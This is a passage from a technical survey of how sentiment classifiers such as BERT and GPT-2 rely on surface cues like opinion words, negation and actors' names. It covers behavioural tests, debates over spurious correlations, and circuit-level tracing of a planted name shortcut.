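- The new values come from real reviews, and the swaps run both ways. A push several times larger than the natural difference may show only that the layer is sensitive.
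- The outcome is the model's own logit difference on the task in question, not the score of a separate classifier, with accuracy reported beside it.
- Random directions have much less effect when they change the activation by the same amount. Swapping sentiment should also leave an unrelated judgement, such as the topic of the review, mostly intact.
- The test covers every layer with the same reviews and token positions. Layer *L* should stand out from its neighbours by more than the differences between separately trained copies of the model.
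- Researchers repeat the test with the later layers' outputs held at their original values, which shows how much those layers compensate. A small effect means little without this check.
- If the direction lies inside an MLP, swapping the whole MLP activation should work as well. The effect should also survive after removing the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix discards.

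## Behavioural tests for reliance on surface cues

Researchers can also test a model with sentences such as "not bad at all", for which counting opinion words gives the wrong label. In these behavioural tests, they change the text but not the model, and check whether the model's label changes when it should. The tests don't require access to activations, so they also work on commercial systems.

### One review, four edits

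Consider the invented review "Marlow is good in this film." A word-counting rule gives every word a fixed weight and answers "positive" if the total is above zero:

$$\text{score}(x)=\sum_i w(x_i)$$

The simplest version scores only opinion words, giving +2 to "good" and −2 to "bad". A trained classifier learns a weight for every word. It might learn −1 for "not", which is more common in negative reviews, +3 for Marlow, whose films the training reviewers liked, and −3 for Cole, whose films they disliked.

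| Edit | Text | Opinion words only | All words | Reader of the whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Marlow is good in this film | Positive (+2) | Positive (+5) | Positive |
| Shuffle the words | film good Marlow this in is | Positive (+2) | Positive (+5) | No clear answer |
| Add a negation | Marlow is not good in this film | Positive (+2) | Positive (+4) | Negative |
| Smallest rewrite that flips the sentiment | Marlow is bad in this film | Negative (−2) | Positive (+1) | Negative |
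| Swap the name | Cole is good in this film | Positive (+2) | Negative (−1) | Positive |

Only the negation test clearly distinguishes a model that understands the sentence from one that counts opinion words. The rewrite and name-swap tests detect a model that relies on names, but a model that counts "good" and "bad" passes both.

Shuffling a sentence doesn't change its word counts, so a changed score shows that the model isn't relying only on those counts. An unchanged label proves little, because a person who saw "film good Marlow this in is" would probably guess "positive" too. A stronger test rearranges the words into another meaningful sentence. "Marlow was good, not bad" and "Marlow was bad, not good" contain the same words, so any rule that only counts words must get one of them wrong.

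### Shuffling the words

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, ran the shuffling test on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks that includes SST-2. They fine-tuned the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on each task. They kept only sentences that a model had labelled correctly, in equal numbers for each label, so accuracy before shuffling was 100 per cent and random guessing would score 50 per cent. The table gives the average accuracy after they shuffled single words or blocks of two or three neighbouring words.

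| Task | Single words | Blocks of two | Blocks of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 84.04 | 88.35 | 90.56 |
| QNLI (does this sentence answer the question?) | 89.42 | 93.85 | 95.32 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 75.69 | 81.89 | 85.18 |
| CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) | 50.69 | 53.98 | 56.36 |

These sentiment models are not pure word counters, because a word counter's accuracy would have stayed at 100 per cent after shuffling. Pham and colleagues measure sensitivity to word order as the share of above-chance accuracy that shuffling removes. Shuffling single words gives a score of 0.32 on SST-2 and 0.99 on CoLA. Suppose that shuffling a sentence either leaves the model's prediction unchanged or makes the model guess at random between two labels. Half of the guesses would still be correct, so the score equals the share of sentences on which the model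 guesses, about a third on SST-2. Some of these changes may occur because shuffled text is unusual, not because the model uses word order in normal sentences.

Pham and colleagues argue that a model with real understanding should reject a shuffled sentence or label it at random. That standard seems too strict for sentiment, because SST-2 has no option to reject a sentence and "thrilling" is evidence of praise in almost any word order. The shuffling result shows that the words are usually enough for the right label, but a model could still use word order when the sentence is intact.

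They also claim that a single word predicts the label of at least 60 per cent of SST-2 sentences. They used LIME, which masks words at random to measure how much each one supports the model's answer. They took the sentences that RoBERTa labelled correctly in all five shuffles and looked up the most important word of each in a dictionary of opinion words. The sentence was positive whenever that word was positive, and negative in 94.4 per cent of cases where the word was negative.

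This is partly circular, because LIME picks the word that best supports the model's answer, and all these answers were correct. In "a good cast in a dull film", it would pick "dull" because the model had already classified the sentence as negative. The dictionary also contained only about 57 per cent of the chosen words, so the 60 per cent figure depends on the assumption that the others behave the same way.

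A training experiment is better evidence that sensitivity to word order helps very little on SST-2. Pham and colleagues trained RoBERTa to detect sentences in which two words had been swapped, then fine-tuned it on SST-2. The extra training lowered accuracy on shuffled SST-2 sentences from 84.26 to 76.97 per cent, so the model had become more sensitive to order. But average accuracy on normal sentences went from 94.50 to 94.22 per cent. The same training slightly improved the average on all four other GLUE tasks they tried.

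### Word counts on original and rewritten reviews

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of IMDb reviews without making unnecessary changes. They tested several classifiers on 488 original reviews and their rewritten versions. One was a support vector machine (SVM) that used only weighted word counts, a trained version of the word-counting rule.

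| Training data | Model | Accuracy on originals (%) | Accuracy on rewrites (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | Word counts | 80.0 | 51.0 |
| 1,700 originals | BERT | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 19,000 originals | Word counts | 87.8 | 60.9 |
| 19,000 originals | BERT | 93.2 | 88.3 |
| 1,700 rewrites | Word counts | 58.3 | 91.2 |
| 1,700 rewrites | BERT | 80.4 | 90.8 |

A classifier trained on the word counts of 19,000 reviews labels 87.8 per cent of the original reviews correctly. A one-block BERT has similar accuracy, so ordinary IMDb accuracy is weak evidence that a model does more than count words.

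The rewrites show how much each model relies on incidental words. Let *e* be the average push towards the correct label from the words that the workers changed, and *r* the push from the words they left alone. In an original review, the two add up. In a rewrite, the new words push towards the new label while the rest still push towards the old one. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, then

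$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{original}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{e+r}{\sigma}\right),\qquad \text{accuracy}_{\text{rewrite}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{e-r}{\sigma}\right)$$

For the models trained on 19,000 reviews, the share $r/(e+r)$ is about 38 per cent for word counts and 10 per cent for BERT. These figures are rough because the new words may be stronger or weaker than the old ones and BERT doesn't simply add up contributions. They fit Kaushik and colleagues' finding that the word-count models gave large positive weights to words like "romantic" and large negative weights to "horror". A romantic film can be terrible, and editors rarely changed such words.

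A word-count model trained on rewrites scores 91.2 per cent on them, two reviews more than BERT with the same training. Counting the right words is enough because the workers mostly changed the sentiment by changing words. BERT's 88.3 per cent on the rewrites therefore shows that it gives more weight to opinion words than to genre. It doesn't prove that BERT reads whole sentences, and it is little evidence of how BERT handles phrases such as "not bad at all".

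In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had researchers instead of crowd workers make the rewrites, which they call contrast sets. BERT's accuracy on IMDb fell from 93.8 per cent on the original reviews to 84.2 per cent on the rewrites, which again numbered 488. On a sample, people scored 94.3 per cent on the originals and 93.9 per cent on the rewrites, so the rewrites were not simply harder to understand.

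BERT labelled both versions of a review correctly in 77.8 per cent of the pairs. It mislabelled 6.2 per cent of the originals and 15.8 per cent of the rewrites. If these errors never fell on the same pair, it would have labelled both versions correctly in 78.0 per cent of the pairs, so it got both wrong in hardly any pairs. In about one pair in five, it must have given both versions the same label, although their sentiment was opposite.

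These failures could come from incidental words, negation, or subtler changes of tone. The main results don't include a word-count baseline for the rewrites, and the published example again replaces many opinion words, turning "promising" into "perfect" and "copious" into "hilarious". Gardner and colleagues warn that contrast sets can show that a model follows a wrong rule but can't confirm that it follows a right one, because no set of rewrites covers every relevant change.

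### Negation and irrelevant names

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested negation more directly with CheckList, a tool that generates many short test sentences from templates. They gave sentences about air travel to three commercial systems and to BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, both fine-tuned on SST-2. A rule that counts only opinion words would pass the first test in the table and fail all the others.

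| Test | Example | BERT failures (%) | RoBERTa failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain opinion word | "I despised that aircraft." | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Negated negative word | "The food is not poor." | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Negation after the opinion word | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Negation well before a positive word | "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 74.0 | 30.2 |
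| Question answered with "no" | "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." | 55.4 | 54.8 |

BERT clearly does more than count opinion words, since it handles most sentences like "The food is not poor." But it usually fails when the negation comes at the end of the sentence or far from the opinion word. The change of subject from films to flights can't be the whole reason, because BERT made no errors on plain opinion words. One would expect such uneven results from a collection of narrow rules, like the neurons in GPT-2 that respond to particular negated phrases. RoBERTa has the same architecture and fails much less often on most of these tests, so BERT's failures don't reflect a limit of encoders.

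The models may be using a cruder rule for the questions answered with "no". A model that treats "no" as a strongly negative word would be right about the fantastic pilot but wrong about "Do I think this company is bad? No." If the templates use positive and negative adjectives about equally often, this model would fail about half the time, which is close to how often both models failed.

These problems are hard to see in standard test data. About 18 per cent of SST-2 validation sentences contain a negation, and BERT labels 91.5 per cent of those correctly, compared with 92.7 per cent of the whole set. Many of these sentences contain other cues to the sentiment, or use a negation in a review that is negative anyway.

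Ribeiro and colleagues also swapped people's names in tweets to airlines. They counted a failure if the label changed and the probability moved by more than 0.1. BERT failed on 6.6 per cent of the tweets and RoBERTa on 2.4 per cent. But both models failed on 10.2 per cent when other neutral words were replaced, so these results are only weak evidence that the models rely on names in particular. They might rely more on actors' names in film reviews.

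The tests showed a much clearer shortcut with words for social groups. For sentences such as "I am a black woman", which express no opinion, BERT always predicted "negative" if the word was "black", "atheist", "gay" or "lesbian", and "positive" if it was "Asian" or "straight".

All these sentiment results describe models from 2018 to 2020. The commercial systems that Ribeiro and colleagues tested in November 2019 failed on 90 to 100 per cent of the sentences with a negation at the end, but those results don't show how the same companies' products perform today. Similarly, the figures for BERT and RoBERTa don't show how ModernBERT or current large language models perform. Those models need the same tests, preferably with new templates, since the published ones may be in their training data.

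### The comparison with inference

BERT's best-known failure from relying on surface cues is in natural language inference. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained on MNLI, a standard inference dataset, use the rule that a sentence implies any other sentence made up of its words. They built HANS, a test set of 30,000 sentence pairs. For half of the pairs, this rule or one of two narrower versions of it gives the wrong answer.

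BERT scored 84.1 per cent on MNLI. On HANS, it was nearly always right when the word-overlap rule gave the correct answer. But it scored 0 per cent on pairs such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", because it always answered that the first implies the second. It did somewhat better on a few other constructions, but still scored below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Crowd workers scored 75 per cent when the second sentence followed from the first and 77 per cent when it didn't, so they did not share BERT's bias.

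The MNLI training data favour the word-overlap rule. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples that support it and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, only the first sentence contains a negation, so a model could handle them with a separate rule about "not". When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, BERT did very well on HANS, and its accuracy on MNLI rose slightly, to 84.4 per cent. Some of the success on HANS came from memorising templates. Still, BERT can use word order when its training rewards it, as it did in Geiger and colleagues' experiments.

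Sentiment models appear to rely less on shortcuts than inference models do. Kaushik and colleagues had workers rewrite film reviews and examples from SNLI, an inference dataset. When the workers rewrote the first sentence of each SNLI pair, BERT's accuracy fell by 36 points, from 90.4 to 54.3 per cent, compared with 5 points on film reviews.

Rewriting a review to reverse its sentiment usually replaces its opinion words, so the cue changes along with the label. But rewriting the first sentence of an inference pair leaves every cue in the second sentence unchanged. Those cues are strong enough that a recurrent network given only the second sentence labelled 69 per cent of SNLI correctly, compared with about 35 per cent for always giving the most common answer.

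The closest equivalent of HANS for sentiment is a test that keeps a sentence's opinion words but changes its meaning. BERT fails on 84.8 per cent of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". It therefore seems that surface cues work better for sentiment than for inference, and that BERT has not learned a sounder rule for sentiment.

More recent work on inference tests whether a model changes its answer when it shouldn't, as well as whether it fails to change it when it should. Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2023), in *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Neural NLI Models*, used sentence pairs such as "I do not have any sugar" and "I do not have any brown sugar". The first implies the second only because of the negation. They replaced "sugar" and "brown sugar" with other word pairs, some of which should change the answer and some of which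 shouldn't.

A BERT model trained on SNLI changed its answer in 35.0 per cent of the cases where it should have, and in 34.1 per cent of those where it shouldn't. It reacted to the new words but hardly at all to how they were related. RoBERTa-large, trained on MNLI, did better, changing its answer in 61.3 and 34.3 per cent of these cases respectively. *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models* (2024), a fuller version of the study, concludes that the models tend to ignore negation markers. The encoders tested are of the same generation as those in the sentiment studies. Measuring both rates would suit sentiment too, because a model that changes its label after every edit would pass a test made only of edits that reverse the sentiment.

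### Whether "great" is a shortcut

Counting opinion words may be a crude way to judge sentiment, but "great" does express praise, so it seems odd to class it with an actor's name as a spurious cue. Researchers disagree about this partly because they define "spurious correlation" differently. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) lists several definitions, including a by-product of how people labelled the data, a feature that works on some examples but not in general, and any correlation between a single word and a label.

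Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, defend the last of these. They argue that in a true test of language understanding, no single word should give away the label, because "amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence. Each word should go equally often with both labels. In their model of how real data depart from this, a person starts from balanced examples but discards a negative example containing "amazing" with probability *r*. The share of positive examples among the remaining ones is

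$$P(\text{positive}\mid\text{amazing})=\frac{1/2}{1/2+(1-r)/2}=\frac{1}{2-r}$$

With *r* = 0.8, that is 83 per cent. Collecting more data doesn't reduce the bias, and makes even small biases statistically detectable.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that this definition ignores whether changing a word changes the sentiment. If reviewers happen to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will correlate with positive labels. But replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

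A special case of his toy grammar shows how much balance the stricter definition demands. Suppose half of all reviews are positive. A share $\beta$ of both the positive and the negative reviews use plain phrases like "is great" or "is disappointing", and the rest negate the opposite word, as in "isn't disappointing" or "isn't great". Then

$$P(\text{positive}\mid\text{positive adjective})=\frac{\beta/2}{\beta/2+(1-\beta)/2}=\beta$$

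If one review in ten uses a negated phrase, a rule based only on the adjective is right 90 per cent of the time. The adjective would be uninformative only if half of all reviews used negated phrases, and no natural collection has a rate close to that.

Eisenstein's distinction is more useful for judging what a sentiment model has learned. Under it, counting "great" is a surface heuristic but not a shortcut, because the word matters to the sentiment. By contrast, Eisenstein says that the sentiment of a film review should not change with the identity of the actors, even if the two are correlated. He adds that telling such cases apart takes knowledge of the task, since the correlations alone look the same.

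His test still leaves a problem with "not". Adding or removing the word changes the sentiment, so it passes as relevant, yet a model that always counts "not" as negative will misclassify "not bad". A word can be relevant even when the model combines it incorrectly with its neighbours. Gardner and colleagues, who take a stricter view, are right that a test of how the model combines words should include many sentences in which opinion words suggest the wrong sentiment.

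### What inputs and outputs leave open

Two models can give the same label to every possible sentence and still store sentiment differently. Suppose the next layer reads an activation *h* only through a matrix *W*. We can rotate the activation with a matrix *Q* and undo the rotation in the weights:

$$(WQ^{\top})(Qh)=Wh$$

The rotated model gives the same output as the original for every review, so no behavioural test can tell them apart. But if a single neuron carried sentiment in *h*, the rotation can spread it over all 768 neurons.

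The form of a rule is just as hard to infer. BERT's 13.2 per cent failure rate on "The food is not poor" and similar sentences might come from one general mechanism for negation that is sometimes too weak, or from dozens of rules for particular phrases, with gaps between them. Only changes inside the model can show which parts handle negation.

Pham and colleagues made one such change for the task of deciding whether a sentence answers a question. They found that 15 of RoBERTa's 144 attention heads link words in the question to similar words in the sentence, whatever their order. Ablating these heads lowered accuracy from 100 to 75.5 per cent, while ablating 15 random ones lowered it only to 97.0.

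The heads affect accuracy, but it is less clear that they provide evidence of a match. If they did, ablating them should mostly make the model miss real answers. Instead, accuracy fell to about 91 per cent on sentences that answer the question and to about 65 per cent (calculated by subtraction) on sentences that don't.

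## Tracing cue words and shortcuts inside the model

Researchers can more easily trace how a cue leads to a label inside a model when they plant the cue themselves, because they then know what the model has learned to use.

### Planting an actor's name

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used actors' names in IMDb reviews as shortcuts and traced their effect through GPT-2. They cut each review to two sentences and swapped the actors' names for others of the same gender. In the training set of 24,862 reviews, one arbitrarily chosen "Good" actor (such as Morgan Freeman) appeared only in positive reviews, and one "Bad" actor (such as Adam Sandler) only in negative ones. The planted names appeared in about 0.3 per cent of the reviews.

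They fine-tuned GPT-2 to answer "A" for negative reviews and "B" for positive ones. They then tested it on three versions of about 10,000 reviews, one with the original actor, one with the Good actor and one with the Bad actor. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over four models trained with different pairs of actors.

| Review | Good actor | Original actor | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
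| Positive | 96.78 | 84.09 | 54.30 |
| Negative | 33.43 | 69.91 | 87.41 |

The name is misleading when the Bad actor appears in a positive review or the Good actor in a negative one. The average loss of accuracy is

$$\frac{(84.09-54.30)+(69.91-33.43)}{2}=\frac{29.79+36.48}{2}\approx 33.1\text{ points}$$

The four models varied widely around this average. In negative reviews, the Good actor lowered accuracy by 24 points in one model and by 51 in another. When planted names appeared in 1 per cent of the training reviews, the models misclassified almost every negative review with the Good actor. At 0.1 per cent, the lowest frequency, two models lost about 15 points on such reviews and the other two lost less than one. Misleading names at this frequency lowered accuracy by about 4 points even when a name went with its usual label only 80 per cent of the time.

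### Following the name to the label

To find out how the name affects the answer, Eshuijs and colleagues used two methods, direct logit attribution and path patching. Both exploit the fact that the residual stream is a sum. At the last token *T*, the final vector is

$$h_T=h_T^{0}+\sum_{\ell,k}\text{head}_T^{\ell,k}+\sum_\ell \text{MLP}_T^{\ell}$$

where *k* numbers the heads in layer $\ell$. Let *u* be the model's output vector for the positive label minus its output vector for the negative one. If we ignore the rescaling before the output, the logit difference is $h_T\cdot u$, so each component adds its own share. Direct logit attribution measures that share, which for a head is $\text{head}_T^{\ell,k}\cdot u$.

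A head's share may have nothing to do with the actor, so path patching compares two versions of the review. In the second version, a random name of the same gender and number of tokens replaces the Bad actor. The researchers run the first version with one component's output taken from the second, but pass the replacement only to a chosen destination. If the destination is the model's output, the logit difference falls by

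$$\big(\text{head}_T^{\ell,k}(\text{Bad})-\text{head}_T^{\ell,k}(\text{random})\big)\cdot u$$

This is the difference between two direct logit attributions, again ignoring the rescaling. A second round of patching uses the heads found in the first round as the destination, which shows where those heads' information comes from.

In 200 positive reviews with the Bad actor, head 11.2 had by far the largest direct effect on the output, followed by 10.10 and 10.6. No MLP had a substantial direct effect. When the name was the Bad actor's, head 11.2 attended to it more and favoured the negative label more strongly. The second round traced the information these heads carry mainly to the first MLP, with smaller contributions from many later ones. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that MLPs at the name's position add information about the actor, which a few late heads then use to push the output towards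 a label.

The search was bound to find some attention heads, because only attention can move information from the name to the last token. But there was no guarantee that it would find so few, or that those heads would write the label directly, without further processing by an MLP.

The paper describes the heads as making a premature decision, before the model has processed the whole review. This makes more sense as a claim about position in the text, because in a decoder the information available at the actor's name excludes the words after it. It can't refer to depth, since the heads are in the last two of GPT-2's 12 layers. BERT attends in both directions, so the same attention pattern there would be much weaker evidence of a premature decision.

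### How much the circuit explains

Eshuijs and colleagues tested this account by running the model on reviews with a random name, but copying in the Bad actor's activations along one route, from the first MLP to the late heads and then to the output. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Review | Random name | Bad actor | Random name with the route patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 83.1 | 63.5 | 72.1 |
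| Negative | 72.2 | 88.8 | 83.6 |

They report that the route reproduces 57 per cent of the Bad actor's effect in positive reviews and 69 per cent in negative ones.

The difference between the two classes may come from measuring accuracy rather than the logit difference. If the logit differences are normally distributed with the same spread in every condition, the accuracies imply that the Bad actor moves the logit difference towards "negative" by 0.61 standard deviations in positive reviews and 0.63 in negative ones. Patching the route moves it by 0.37 and 0.39, about three fifths of the effect in each class. On this rough estimate, the name shifts the logit difference by about the same amount whatever the review's sentiment, as it would under a rule that adds up word weights.

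Switching off the heads affected the shortcut more than this partial result suggests. The researchers chose which heads to switch off by how strongly each head's output favoured either label.

| Review | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, original actor | 82.5 | 82.2 |
| Positive, Bad actor | 62.9 | 81.4 |
| Negative, original actor | 72.5 | 73.1 |
| Negative, Good actor | 31.6 | 61.8 |

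The average loss from misleading names fell from 30 points to 6. The Bad actor's effect on positive reviews almost disappeared, although the patched route had reproduced only 57 per cent of it. The gap most likely arises because the route includes only the first MLP as a source, while switching off a head also blocks what it receives from later MLPs. Much of the unexplained effect would then pass through the same heads. Alternatively, the threshold may have selected more heads than the three in the circuit.

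Accuracy with the original actors hardly changed, so the model can judge ordinary reviews without these heads. Other heads might have compensated for the loss, as Eshuijs and colleagues note, though little of the network comes after layer 11. None of the three heads is among the nine in the sentiment circuit of GPT-2 small, but fine-tuning may have changed what each head does.

A heuristic can therefore be localised. If a researcher finds that a few heads control a sentiment label, those heads might carry the sentence's sentiment or only an actor's name. Switching heads off leaves the same ambiguity, since here it removed a shortcut and left ordinary classification almost intact.

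This result comes from a decoder with a planted shortcut that was perfectly reliable in training. The most important heads differed between training runs, although they were always in layers 9 to 11. Eshuijs and colleagues found that common shortcuts used a few components and rarer ones used more. But in the models with the rarest names, the Good actor barely affected accuracy on negative reviews, so the wider spread may partly be noise. Natural shortcuts are likely to be weaker than a planted name and could be less localised.

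*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) gives a newer example outside sentiment. Misleading cues in physics problems lowered a Qwen model's confidence. Removing four attention heads in layer 16 more than reversed the drop, with a recovery of 1.87 on a scale where 1 is full recovery. One head accounted for 1.85 of this. Random changes of the same size recovered only 0.02, and accuracy on other problems stayed about the same. The heads also mattered for a second type of cue, but much less for a third. A linear probe found nearly unrelated directions for the first two types (cosine 0.018), so the same heads can be responsible for cues with very different probe directions.

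### Dividing a head's output among the words

Eshuijs and colleagues turned their findings into a detection method called Head-based Token Attribution (HTA). A head's output is a weighted sum over token positions, so its effect on the label can be split between them. For position *j*, HTA computes

$$\text{HTA}_j=\sum_{\text{selected heads}}a_{Tj}\,(Vh_j)\cdot u$$

where $a_{Tj}$ is the attention from the last token to position *j*, and $Vh_j$ is what the head reads there. This takes a single pass through the model, while LIME needs many.

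HTA was about as good as LIME at ranking planted names above random ones, and left a wider gap between their scores. Integrated gradients, which adds up a model's sensitivity to its input as that input changes gradually from blank to real, did worse. In a review without a planted name that ended in "4/10", HTA gave the most credit to "10". A decoder can't determine the sentiment of a rating until it reads the second number.

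This example also shows a weakness of HTA, which assigns credit to the position a head reads from, even if the information there came from other words. If a model collects the sentiment of a clause at the full stop, HTA will make the full stop look like the cue. The researchers warn about this themselves, and Tigges and colleagues' results on commas and full stops in Pythia suggest it could happen often.

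### Looking for shortcuts in BERT

Most work on BERT identifies which words affect the label but doesn't trace them through the network. In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) started with the attention from [CLS] to each word in BERT's last layer, averaged it over the heads, and weighted it by the model's confidence in its label.

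In SST-2, the highest-ranked words included "terrific", "impeccable" and "exhilarating", which are good evidence of praise. To separate such words from shortcuts, the researchers looked for words that mattered in SST-2's film reviews but not in Yelp reviews. They then replaced each remaining word with synonyms and kept those whose replacement changed the model's accuracy. The table gives the share of the top 50 words that human annotators judged to be shortcuts.

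| Dataset | Attention only | After comparing datasets | After swapping synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen products | 78% | 100% | 100% |

The kitchen shortcuts are mostly brands and objects, such as "Cuisinart" and "utensils". But the annotators judged only whether a word determines the sentiment of its sentences, not whether BERT relies on it. The synonym swaps are better evidence of reliance, though a rare synonym can cause errors for other reasons. Masking the confirmed shortcuts during training changed accuracy on other datasets by between −0.2 and +1.4 points, so the model seems to have depended on them only modestly.

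Attention in the last layer is also a poor guide to the mechanism. By then, the vector at "Spielberg" can contain information from the whole review, so a head that attends to that position may not be using the name itself. Attention weights also don't show what information the head takes from that position. Averaging over 12 heads would obscure a shortcut that depends mainly on one head, as the shortcut in GPT-2 did. *Deneb-Vritra* notes that researchers dispute whether attention weights explain predictions. Wang, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such methods may not accurately reflect how a model works.

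Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested whether methods that score input words can find a shortcut known to be there. They added artificial tokens to reviews so that the label depended on a single token, on a token that counted only if another special token was present, or on the order of two tokens. BERT labelled at least 99.7 per cent of the artificial test examples correctly, while models trained without the shortcuts scored 50 per cent, so BERT had learned to use the tokens.

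The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top for BERT. For methods tested in several versions, it shows the result for one of the better versions.

| Method | SST-2: one token | SST-2: token in context | SST-2: order | IMDb: one token | IMDb: token in context | IMDb: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
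| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The best method, also one of the simplest, uses the length of the gradient, $\lVert\nabla_{x_i}f\rVert$, where $x_i$ is the input vector of word *i* and *f* is the model's score. This length measures how strongly small changes to the word's vector can affect the score. Averaging the gradient's coordinates instead gave only 0.34 to 0.46, probably because positive and negative values cancel. The ranking of methods depends on the architecture. In a recurrent network, gradient times input found every single-token shortcut, while gradient length found only about half of the tokens in the two-token cases. All these figures come from a single training run.

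Attribution methods also disagree on natural reviews. In one SST-2 sentence, gradient length gave the word "eastwood" the highest score, while LIME and gradient times input gave it the lowest. Whether BERT appears to rely on that name therefore depends on the method.

A method can rank the planted tokens perfectly without revealing the rule that links them to the label. In the third case, gradient length ranks both planted tokens at the top, but it has no sign and doesn't show that their order determines the label. It also doesn't identify a layer, head or direction in BERT. Bastings and colleagues note that such scores don't reveal a model's logic or how its inputs interact.

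In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) looked for natural shortcuts in BERT by editing text. They had a language model propose surface patterns and used statistical tests to select those that correlated with a label. GPT-4o then rewrote examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label. For 9 of 10 patterns in natural language inference, removing the pattern significantly lowered the probability BERT gave the associated label. For sentiment, the same test found no effect for any of 5 word patterns on SST-2 or 8 on IMDb.

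They regard this result as expected, since these words express the sentiment itself. A model that counts opinion words would also produce it, because replacing "terrific" with "excellent" changes neither the correct label nor the number of opinion words. The test therefore suggests that BERT doesn't depend on these particular words, but it can't show whether BERT combines opinion words correctly. The sentiment result also comes from a single trained model.

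Ravuru and Srivastava made one change inside BERT, using LEACE to erase the directions associated with the verified inference shortcuts. Accuracy on the standard inference test fell by about 15 points, which suggests that the shortcuts share directions with information needed for the task. Negation, for example, is both a shortcut and real evidence in inference. In GPT-2, however, removing a few heads disabled the planted-name shortcut with almost no loss in performance. None of these studies planted the same names in BERT and patched the name's position and [CLS] layer by layer, though that would be interesting.

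### Emotional scenes without emotion words

Researchers can also remove the obvious cue words and see whether a model still recognises the feeling. For *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026), a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 short scenes that suggest an emotion through events and behaviour, without emotion words, sentiment phrases or descriptions of a character's inner state. One conveys grief through a table set for two, an untouched plate, a photo and a small urn. The scenes cover eight emotions, with three topics for each. The great majority contain no words from a dictionary of emotion words.

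Keeman compared the scenes with 96 neutral texts on the same topics and with 80 texts from an existing dataset that contain words like "devastated" or "furious". He tested six decoders from the Llama and Gemma families. The probes read the vector at the colon after "Answer" at the end of a prompt. Their scores are AUROC values, where 1 is perfect and guessing scores 0.5, although Keeman compares them to 12.5 per cent, the chance level for accuracy. The last two columns count the layers where switching off the attention or MLP block lowered accuracy by more than 20 per cent.

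| Model | Emotional or neutral: ceiling reached | Eight emotions, with words | Eight emotions, without | Critical attention blocks, with / without words | Critical MLP blocks, with / without words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, instruct | Layer 4 of 16 | 0.999 | 0.933 | 1 / 12 | 4 / 14 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, base | Layer 6 of 16 | 1.000 | 0.954 | 2 / 7 | 3 / 10 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | Layer 3 of 32 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0 / 1 | 4 / 4 |
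| Llama-3-8B, base | Layer 4 of 32 | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 2 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruct | Layer 4 of 42 | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | Layer 5 of 42 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 |

Probes could distinguish emotional scenes from neutral texts almost perfectly within the first 9 to 38 per cent of each network, even when the texts contained no emotion words. Identifying the emotion was slightly harder without such words, especially in the smallest models. Keeman concludes that models have separable mechanisms for detecting emotional significance and categorising it, and he calls the idea that emotion circuits merely spot keywords "falsified".

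The first mechanism is different from sentiment. Grief and ecstasy both count as emotional, so a probe can separate them from neutral text without representing whether they are positive or negative. The eight-way probe is more relevant because it has to distinguish pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones.

The claim that naming an emotion without keywords needs many layers holds mainly for the 1B models. The 8B and 9B models had at most one critical attention block and four critical MLP blocks, with or without keywords. Even in the small models, the number of critical layers may partly reflect the task's difficulty. If a model's answers are less certain without keywords, the same disturbance will change more of them, and more layers will pass the threshold for being critical. In the 1B instruct model, switching off attention in layer 9 lowered accuracy by 52.5 per cent with keywords and 91.7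 per cent without. The same layer mattered in both cases, so the keyword-free task might use much the same computation with less margin for error.

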